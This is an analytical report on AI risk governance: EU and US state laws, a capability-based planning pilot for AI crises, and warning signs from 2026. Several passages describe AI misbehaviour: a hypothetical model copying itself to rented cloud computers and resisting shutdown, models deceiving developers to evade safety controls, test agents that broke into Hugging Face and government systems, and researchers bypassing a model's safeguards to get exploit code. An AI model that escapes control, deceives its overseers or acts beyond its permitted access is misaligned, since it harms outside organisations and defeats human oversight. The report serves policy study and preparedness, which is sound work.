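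Forecasting when a model will reach a risk tier is a better use of forecasting than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If a company writes in January that it has a 70% chance of reaching the next biological tier by December, the AI Office will know within a year whether it did. After a dozen such forecasts from several companies, the office could tell which companies tend to be surprised by their own models. Forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, so the office might reasonably ask companies to have safeguards ready well before the median forecast date.

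The Code exempts signatories from protecting a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible for an individual company, since a thief would gain little. But whenever a more capable open model is released, companies with less capable models no longer have to protect them. This is the problem of a rising baseline that critics of marginal risk describe.

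### Qualified alerts and the Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission a scientific panel of independent experts, so the Commission does not have to rely on what companies report. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, the Commission selects the panel's members for their up-to-date expertise in AI, and they advise and support the AI Office.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company. The Commission can then investigate after informing the board of member states' representatives, but the alert doesn't oblige it to act.

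A survey like the Delphi study could not support an alert by itself. The Delphi panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities covers every model in the world until autumn 2030, but an alert must identify a particular model and a concrete risk. A better basis would be a test showing that a newly released model could complete an attack on a power company without help. The survey could still help the scientific panel decide which models and abilities to examine first.

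Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can:

- demand documents and information from the company
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
- require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk
- restrict the model's sale, or order the company to withdraw or recall it
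- fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The power to withdraw a model may matter more, since losing access to the European market could cost the company much more. The legal test for requiring safeguards also depends on judgement. A percentage estimate of risk could be part of the evidence, but no percentage automatically triggers the power to require them.

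The Commission needs skilled people to use these powers well. The chairs of the drafting group wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for the office, and they proposed a separate foresight unit. Without one, nobody may have time to read a company's forecast of when it will reach the next tier.

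### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Unlike the EU, California puts numbers in its definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and the model must have done at least one of the following:

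- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The numbers in SB 53 describe how bad an event would be. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer must judge whether a 0.1% chance counts.

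| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | Single event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property | Yes |
| EU systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |
| SB 53 catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | Yes |
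| Delphi catastrophic outcome | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | No |

The published estimate closest to California's definition is the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for its smaller event, very roughly 16% by 2031. California's definition is wider in that it counts serious injuries and much smaller losses, but narrower in that it counts them only if the model did one of the three things the definition lists.

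That list leaves out errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which forecasters considered one of the most likely causes of the smaller event. If an AI system wrote faulty code for a power grid and the blackout killed 60 people, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the event, even though more than 50 people had died. Nobody would have built a weapon, and the system would have committed no crime and remained under its developer's control. The law also wouldn't cover losses from thousands of separate frauds, because they don't come from a single incident.

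A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes the developer's voluntary promises enforceable. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company could replace a commitment not to release a model that reaches a certain capability level with a commitment to "consider appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break.

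Large developers must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. This requirement covers a stage that the EU definition may miss, since companies often use a powerful model to write code or run research before they sell it.

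Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and harm caused by a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Developers must report such deception even if it hurts nobody, so officials could learn of a warning sign before a disaster. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

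An emergency office is an unusual but practical recipient for this information because it already knows which hospitals and utilities would have to respond to an attack. It is less likely to have staff who can judge whether a developer's risk assessment is technically sound, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to test the model, which the Commission has.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It now follows California's law closely, with a few differences. Developers have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

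The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties closer to California's.

The difference affects how probabilities can be used in law. Under the original version, a court might have had to decide how likely a disaster must be for releasing a model to be unreasonable, and expert estimates could have been part of the argument. Under the final version, a court would usually decide whether the company published its framework, followed it and reported what went wrong, which doesn't require deciding how dangerous AI is.

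### Which of the Delphi panel's top risks the laws cover

The safety rules in the EU and California focus on what a single model might do, so they cover dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks much better than risks from the behaviour of companies and states.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* makes it possible to check for the same pattern in US federal policy. It sorts more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents, most of them from the United States, by the same 24 risks that the Delphi panel rated. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used this work to examine 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each risk and how many gave it "good coverage", meaning explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph long.

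| Delphi panel's five most severe risks | Chance of catastrophic outcome by 2030 | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Federal documents: mentions | Federal documents: good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Yes | Yes | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Indirectly | Indirectly | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Yes | Yes | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Not a compulsory risk | No | 21 | 1 |
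| False information | 12.8% | Partly, as manipulation | No | 91 | 25 |

Power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment all stayed above 10% in the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, but at most ten of the documents cover any of them well. Power centralisation has the least coverage of the three, with only 3% of the documents mentioning it and just one describing measures against it in any detail. By contrast, 332 documents mention the security of AI systems and 73 cover it well.

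The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar pattern across its whole collection, with power centralisation and environmental harm among the least covered risks. It suggests that lawmakers find it easier to write rules where a legal concept already exists, as for privacy and security. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, company frameworks and other instruments against 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if its rules on the risk are backed by enforcement, and found an average of 0.64. He is more suspicious of the pattern, arguing that companies' frameworks deal with risks where safety helps the companies to keep growing, and ignore those where the companies are part of the problem, such as market concentration and lost jobs.

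The scores are one person's judgement, and they date from April 2026, before the Commission could enforce its rules. But the argument about incentives is plausible, and it is relevant to the laws too. Chin notes that companies already concentrated on testing for weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The EU and California built their laws around nearly the same list. Another, more innocent explanation for this focus is that a developer can test for these dangers in a single model. Nobody can test whether a model will concentrate power, because that depends on who owns it, what competitors do and how governments respond.

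Competition law partly covers power centralisation, since it can block mergers or stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals. Hung and colleagues' collection leaves out general laws, so its count of one understates the existing protection. But competition law was written for markets, and a company could help a government monitor its opponents without breaking any competition rule. One participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, since those who build AI are often best placed to collect its benefits and use them to stay ahead. Technical safeguards would do little to prevent developers from keeping their lead in this way.

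The EU definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so a company that signed the Code could add power centralisation to its list of risks. It would have little reason to, since it would then have to decide how much of its own power was acceptable.

More than a third of the federal documents mention the risk from competitive dynamics, but only 16% of those cover it well. Developers are racing each other, so a duty on any one of them doesn't address the risk directly. Binding rules can help indirectly. If every leading developer has to spend a month testing before release, none loses its place by doing so. This works only among companies under the same rules, and much of the race that worries experts is between countries.

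### How far to trust the counts

The most important limitation is that Hung and colleagues measured legislative attention, which doesn't show how much protection the laws provide. Their collection includes bills that never passed, and one enforceable law can have more effect than 50 failed proposals. It also leaves out laws passed by states, so SB 53 isn't in the totals.

The mapping team classified the documents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had performed best when the team compared several AI models with human experts on six documents. Six documents are too few to show how often the model makes mistakes across hundreds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the scores as indicative and warns that the classifications sometimes count a risk as covered simply because a text contains language about governance. Such errors could easily explain a difference between 41 and 48 documents, but are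 unlikely to explain one between 1 and 48, especially since the known bias is towards finding too much coverage.

The counts for competition need particular care because US policy documents often describe an AI race as something to win. Under the instructions, a document should count only if it addresses the risk itself. Someone would have to read a sample of the 251 documents to see how many warn against racing and how many encourage it.

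Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the panel's ratings of which sectors are vulnerable. Experts gave finance and insurance the highest median rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 20% of the documents that discuss AI-enabled fraud also mention finance or insurance. This gap may be less worrying because banks are already among the most heavily regulated businesses. It still gives financial regulators a reason to check whether their existing fraud rules work against phone calls that use synthetic voices.

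Some of the gaps would take time to close even if Congress wanted to. Hung and colleagues found that some enacted measures took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. That is more than a third of the five years the Delphi panel was asked about, and it doesn't include the time needed to write regulations or hire inspectors.

### The case for these laws and the case against them

The economic case for binding rules is that competition pushes developers to take too little care. Voluntary openness also seems fragile. ComplexDiscovery reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. A legal duty to publish a framework at least requires the least open companies to disclose something.

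These laws mainly require testing, records and reports, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to burdensome rules applies only weakly to them. A government doesn't need to accept the Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% to think that a company should report it when its model evades control. The reports would also give forecasters records they now lack, so the next set of estimates could be based on more than judgement.

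The strongest practical objection is that a company can comply by writing the framework, running the tests and filing the report, yet still release a dangerous model because the tests missed something or the company accepted too much risk. Paperwork may even make matters worse if officials treat a complete file as evidence that somebody has checked the risk. Hung and colleagues raise a related concern about federal documents that direct agencies to make a plan for AI security but give no criteria for judging it. They think some of these directions may be symbolic, though they accept that texts can also be kept short and general deliberately, to keep rules flexible.

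The EU is better protected against this problem than California because the Commission can test a model itself, although its ability to find what the company missed depends on the staff it can hire. The penalties also differ. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large, and a negligible share for the biggest. A developer might treat the fine as a business expense, but it would probably worry more about the publicity.

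Letting companies set their own thresholds is harder to defend, because someone who profits from a release shouldn't normally decide how much danger everyone else must accept. But regulators couldn't just copy a limit from another industry, because they lack the risk models needed to check it. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies define the tests for now and have the AI Office publish their acceptance criteria side by side. If one company required strong safeguards at the second risk tier and another only at the third, the less strict company would have to explain why. The regulator could later make the better practice the minimum for all companies.

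In the United States there is also a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. Developers and many federal politicians argue that a company can't sensibly follow 50 different laws for a model it releases everywhere at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

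The complaint about conflicting rules is fair in principle, but the laws passed so far conflict little. New York's law largely copies California's SB 53. METR (2025) has drafted a template for a safety framework that combines the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, so a company may be able to write one document for both. The remaining conflicts are mostly over details such as reporting deadlines, and a company can meet all the deadlines by following the shortest one. California's emergency office may also accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

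A single federal law would still be better than several state laws if it gave an agency more staff and legal power to test models than any state is likely to have. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating such an agency, the country would lose the incident reports it is only now starting to collect.

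## A pilot of planning by government capability instead of likelihood

The incident reports that California and New York require are useful only if the officials who receive them can respond to an incident. To address this problem, five researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce proposed in August 2026 that governments stop ranking AI disasters by likelihood and instead work out what they would need to be able to do in many different ones (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). Their pilot borrows from decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods for planning without agreed probabilities.

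### Testing plans against many futures

A planner using these methods lists a wide range of possible futures, tests every plan against all of them, and prefers plans that do acceptably in most. Suppose a town is deciding how to protect its water supply and riverside. The table shows each plan's total cost in millions of pounds, including any damage the plan fails to prevent.

| Plan | Little change | Drier summers | Wetter winters | Both |
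|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Large reservoir | 40 | 40 | 110 | 110 |
| Flood wall | 30 | 110 | 30 | 110 |
| Small reservoir and low wall, both extendable | 25 | 45 | 45 | 70 |

If the town can bear a cost of up to £75 million, the extendable plan is acceptable in all four futures, while each of the other plans is acceptable in only two. The town can therefore choose the extendable plan without knowing which future will arrive. But if there were good evidence that "little change" was 95% likely, with the remaining 5% split evenly among the other three futures, doing nothing would cost £5 million on average and the extendable plan about £26 million. By choosing the extendable plan, the town would spend an average of £21 million more to be ready for futures that probably won't happen.

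Dutch officials plan flood defences in a similar way. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* describes how they keep several strategies ready and switch between them as conditions change. Planners first work out the conditions under which a defence would no longer be good enough, then use climate scenarios to estimate when those conditions will arrive. Suppose a storm barrier can cope with a metre of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by a centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to build. The government has to start building when the rise reaches 70 centimetres, whatever year that is. If the sea starts rising by two centimetres a year, it has to start at 40.

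The Dutch therefore need signposts, measurements they can use to decide when to change course. Severe floods make poor signposts because they are so rare that a trend would take decades to show. Instead, a Signal Group of experts from the weather service, the statistics office and research institutes follows eight indicators and reports every year. Its warning that sea-level rise might be accelerating led the minister to start a research programme in 2019. Officials can adjust the strategies every year, and they review the whole programme every six years. In the September 2026 review, the commissioner called for spending on water to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, and for work to begin on replacing the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, according to Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

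Such plans are harder to carry out than to revise. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that the first phase of freshwater projects cost 40% more than budgeted. The late projects included a system for continuously measuring the flow along a branch of the Rhine, which was four years behind schedule. Without such measurements, planners may notice too late that conditions have changed.

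### Building the scenarios and the list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues began with four classes of threat. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the capability in few hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
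| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is the capability in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the capability in few hands? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

A full set would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to be empty. The team chose scenarios for variety, not likelihood, because a list drawn up without fixed axes tends to reflect current worries. In the 2000s, for example, the US government used 15 national planning scenarios to work out which emergency capabilities it needed. Twelve of them involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

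The team listed 65 capabilities in the pilot, each consisting of a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off a model that people are already using.

### One scenario, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

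The developer might notice an unusual transfer of data, but the cloud company might see only a new customer who pays on time and uses a lot of processors. If the developer missed the transfer, a government would learn of it only if the cloud company had a reason to investigate and someone to report it to. Even a developer that noticed at once could have up to 15 days to report it under California's law, unless lives were in imminent danger.

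It is just as unclear which department would be in charge. In the UK, the technology department keeps the register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, but if the copies began attacking hospitals, the health department would be involved within hours. The Cabinet Office has written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which the UK government says set out roughly when it would take over from the lead department. In June, a minister told Parliament that the energy department leads on a national power cut, from assessment to recovery (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th June 2026*, 2026). The government doesn't appear to have published an equivalent answer for a runaway AI model.

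The agency in charge would then need the power to see cloud companies' records and order them to switch machines off. If the machines were abroad, it would need another government to do the same.

To rate a capability, the team breaks a scenario into points in time and finds the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action can reach its target. Suppose the model escapes on Monday, the developer notices on Wednesday, and copies are running at three more companies by Saturday. The need to switch off the computers exists from Monday, but nobody knows until Wednesday, so the team would judge the shutdown as if it happened on Wednesday. If a government without prior preparation could not organise a shutdown before Saturday, the team would count this as a capability the government has to build in advance.

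### Scoring and the five decision rules

The ratings begin with three yes-or-no gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

The team then scores effectiveness from 1 to 3, where 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. It also scores side effects from 1 to 3, where 1 means the action has no downside beyond the money and effort it takes. Each scenario has a severity score too, where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

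Five rules turn the ratings into priorities. The last two columns apply them to the runaway model, using invented ratings. The scenario has a severity of 2, and both switching off the rented computers and mobilising government agencies are necessary. Switching off the computers scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, while mobilising agencies scores 2 and 1.

| Rule | A capability counts if | Switching off computers | Mobilising agencies |
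|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects at most 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects at most 2 | Yes | No |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 | No | Yes |
| No substitute | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | The same, and severity is 3 | No | No |

The team repeats this for every scenario, then ranks the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one matters, without using any probabilities.

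### What the pilot found

Institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which institutional mobilisation counted in 4% of scenarios and cutting off a deployed model counted in 32%, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the general pattern holds up, a government could start on coordination before agreeing how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept.

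The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems because the rules overlap. Anything that passes "do no harm" also passes "no regret", and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "no substitute". A capability can pass four of the five rules even if it is only partly effective, and coordination helps at least a little in most emergencies. The fifth rule requires a decisive effect, and it produced a different ranking.

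The team also found only one rated capability that a government could improvise in most cases. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, since health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, while few officials have had to shut down someone else's AI model.

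Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of them may in effect have none. If 12 capabilities each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 28%. But a yes-or-no test of necessity doesn't measure partial success. For example, a government that shut down half the copies of the AI might still gain a week to find the rest.

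These results come from 13 of the 65 capabilities. Members of the research team assigned the ratings themselves, and each capability received at most two. Any of the 52 unrated capabilities might have ranked first. The team says it holds the ranking "lightly" and offers it as a demonstration of the method. The natural next test would be for outside specialists, including people who have managed real emergencies, to rate the same 13 without seeing the first scores.

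### The UK's assessment and plans for loss of control

The UK already checks its capabilities across government. The Cabinet Office reports that its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge the findings. The assessment is internal, and in its public account the Cabinet Office says only that the government is addressing the "systemic findings".

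British officials assessed how ready the country is, while the pilot asked what any competent government would need, without auditing what a particular one has. The UK also tests itself against reasonable worst-case scenarios. Since AI has no entry of its own in the public register, the assessment may never have tested a response to a runaway model. It does cover much of the aftermath, because the UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share. Stockpiles and emergency teams are as useful after a blackout caused by AI as after one caused by a storm, but they don't help find copies of a runaway model.

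China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that they could contain such an incident.

Plans written specifically for loss of control go into more detail than the pilot does. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against attempts to regain control. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For a system that resists, he proposes that officials first isolate the affected machines, then shut down parts of the network and deny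 the system computing power. As a last resort, they would cut the electricity supply, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

He also explains that switching off the rented computers in the earlier example would not be enough. If a dormant copy survived on another device, the crisis would start again when the machines came back on, so officials have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. However, his plan leaves out detection and verification, which a response to the escaped model would have to start with. He describes Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) as thorough and more specific than the other plans.

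Mengesha and colleagues object that such work covers only one class of threat. That limit matters for a ministry that can't afford a separate team for each class. But the pilot's categories are too broad to guide an emergency response, since "contain compute" doesn't specify whom an official should call. A government could use a matrix like theirs to decide which capabilities to build first, then use a detailed plan to build them.

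### Whether a government can do without likelihoods

The pilot leaves probabilities out of its calculations, but the choice of scenarios partly takes their place. Every scenario counts equally, so the ranking depends on how many scenarios of each type are in the library, as Mengesha and colleagues concede.

Suppose a library has eight scenarios in each of four classes, one of which is cyberattacks. Capability A helps in all eight cyber scenarios and two of the other 24. Capability B helps in none of the cyber scenarios and 12 of the others. B ranks first because it helps in 38% of the scenarios, compared with 31% for A. Suppose another team treats criminal and state cyberattacks as separate classes, with eight scenarios each, and A helps in all 16. A now helps in 45% of the scenarios and B in 30%, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

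The axes have the same effect. One axis for loss of control is whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly, so half of the loss-of-control scenarios in a full set assume it has. An official who thinks this unlikely before 2030 would still be planning as if the chance were even. The team also compared its library with five possible worlds that the UK's Government Office for Science has described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but only about 14% fitted the one called "Slow Burn". How much to spend preparing for the other 86% depends partly on how likely slow progress is.

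Planners also need likelihoods when they can't afford every useful measure. The Delta Programme's measures are expected to cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, but its budget is about €29 billion, so Dutch officials can't build everything that would help in some possible future. Their flood protection standard is also a probability. Under the Delta Programme's *Delta decision*, nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000 by 2050, and protection must be stronger where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. Dutch adaptive planning therefore still uses probabilities, which the country's engineers can estimate far better for floods than anyone can for AI.

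The missing probabilities matter more for expensive measures. Suppose naming a lead agency for AI emergencies and rehearsing with it costs £2 million a year and would save £1 billion in a crisis. That is worth doing if the yearly chance of a crisis is above 0.2%. A standby system that cost £200 million a year and saved the same amount would need a chance above 20%. People with very different views on AI could all support the rehearsal, but they would have to debate the likelihood of a crisis before buying the standby system. The pilot's most practical recommendations are cheap. They are to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check in advance that officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

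For the expensive choices, an official can ask how much the weights would have to change to alter the answer. In the example above, A beats B whenever cyber scenarios carry more than about 29% of the total weight. She therefore needs to judge only whether cyber crises account for more than that share of the harm she is trying to prevent, not the exact probability of every scenario. If her advisers' estimates of the share range from 35% to 60%, they can disagree and still choose A. If the estimates range from 10% to 60%, the matrix still shows them which disagreement to work on.

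The method also has no triggers for when a government should pay for capabilities that can wait. Mengesha and colleagues left these out deliberately, but recommend revisiting the scenarios whenever agreed signposts appear, because the American planning scenarios kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. The Dutch have eight indicators for this purpose, and a government planning for AI this way would first have to choose its own.

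## Warning signs in 2026 and how governments responded

A measurement is a good signpost if it is more likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't, and appears early enough for someone to act. In 2026 AI companies reported several events that might qualify, including attacks by their own test agents on outside organisations. The US government reacted to one warning within days, while its other reactions took weeks or had no clear link to a particular event. The government does not seem to have followed a published rule that set its response in advance in any of these cases.

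### How a sign should change an estimate

Suppose an official puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 20%, and a certain sign is twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming, say 60% rather than 30%. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 end in catastrophe, and the sign appears in 12 of those. It also appears in 24 of the other 80. If she sees the sign, 12 of the 36 futures she could be in end in catastrophe, so her estimate should rise to 33%.

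Using odds gives the same answer faster. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the sign is if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Here it is 2, so multiplying the odds by it gives 2 to 4, or 33%.

If the sign doesn't appear, she is in one of the other 64 futures. Eight of those end in catastrophe, so her estimate should fall to 12.5%. An official who raises her estimate after every warning sign but never lowers it after a year without one is updating incorrectly.

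The same sign would move an official who started at 1% only to about 2%. Two people can therefore agree about what a warning means and still have very different estimates afterwards. Moving someone from 1% to 20% would take between four and five signs of this strength, and they would have to be independent, so three newspaper articles about the same hack would count as one.

Some alarming news is about equally likely whether the risk of catastrophe is high or low (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should not change estimates of that risk. For example, the number of reported AI incidents will probably rise now that California requires developers to report them, whether or not the systems have become more dangerous.

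### The indicators available

Governments can already watch several measurements, but each has a weakness.

| Indicator | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Whether a new model can carry out attacks that earlier ones could not | Ability alone doesn't show how many people will misuse it |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Whether a model has reached a level that its developer considered dangerous beforehand | Each developer chooses its own level |
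| Incident reports | How AI systems behave in real conditions | Better reporting also raises the count |
| Recorded cybercrime losses | Whether harm is growing | The figures arrive late and don't isolate AI's share |
| Short-run forecasts | Whether AI keeps surprising the experts | Vague forecasts can't be scored |

Even a precise figure can be hard to interpret, as cybercrime losses show. For 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the FBI to record losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. If losses keep growing at their average rate since 2022, when they were $10.3 billion, they will reach about $27 billion. A result near that figure would be plausible in either scenario, so it would barely change an official's estimate. The median forecasts for 2031 are further apart, at $46 billion and $70 billion, but the period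 covered by the 2030 estimates will have ended by then.

Forecasts are useful as indicators only if people can later check whether they were right. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without a slowdown, AI could within six to 12 months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The deadline is short enough to check, but "could be capable" has no probability attached. If no such swarm has appeared by September 2027, Amodei could reasonably reply that the ability existed and nobody used it.

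### The June directive on two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

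Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. The US government learned of the Amazon report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

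Anthropic's account suggests a false alarm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon result had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the researchers would have got it whether or not Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

That evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Officials may have had information they did not publish, and they had to decide before the later tests were available. If the bypass had exposed an ability that no other model had, waiting two weeks for a full review could have been a serious mistake. Governments that act early enough to address real dangers will probably also act on some false alarms.

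The stronger criticism is that nobody outside the government could tell what had triggered the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that officials published neither the order nor their reasons for it. It gives a 2018 export law as the most likely basis, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, but never one this broad.

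The government could act quickly because it already had a legal power, even though it had not published a threshold for using it. The lack of a published threshold also led some people to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. With a published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether a rival's model would have received the same treatment. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's claim that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

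Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so users were still affected after the controls ended.

### Test agents that attacked outside organisations

In an attack from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the incident the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen.

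OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry by 11 September, about eight weeks after the attack.

Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's and the Census Bureau's. The company said the models had reached only public information. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

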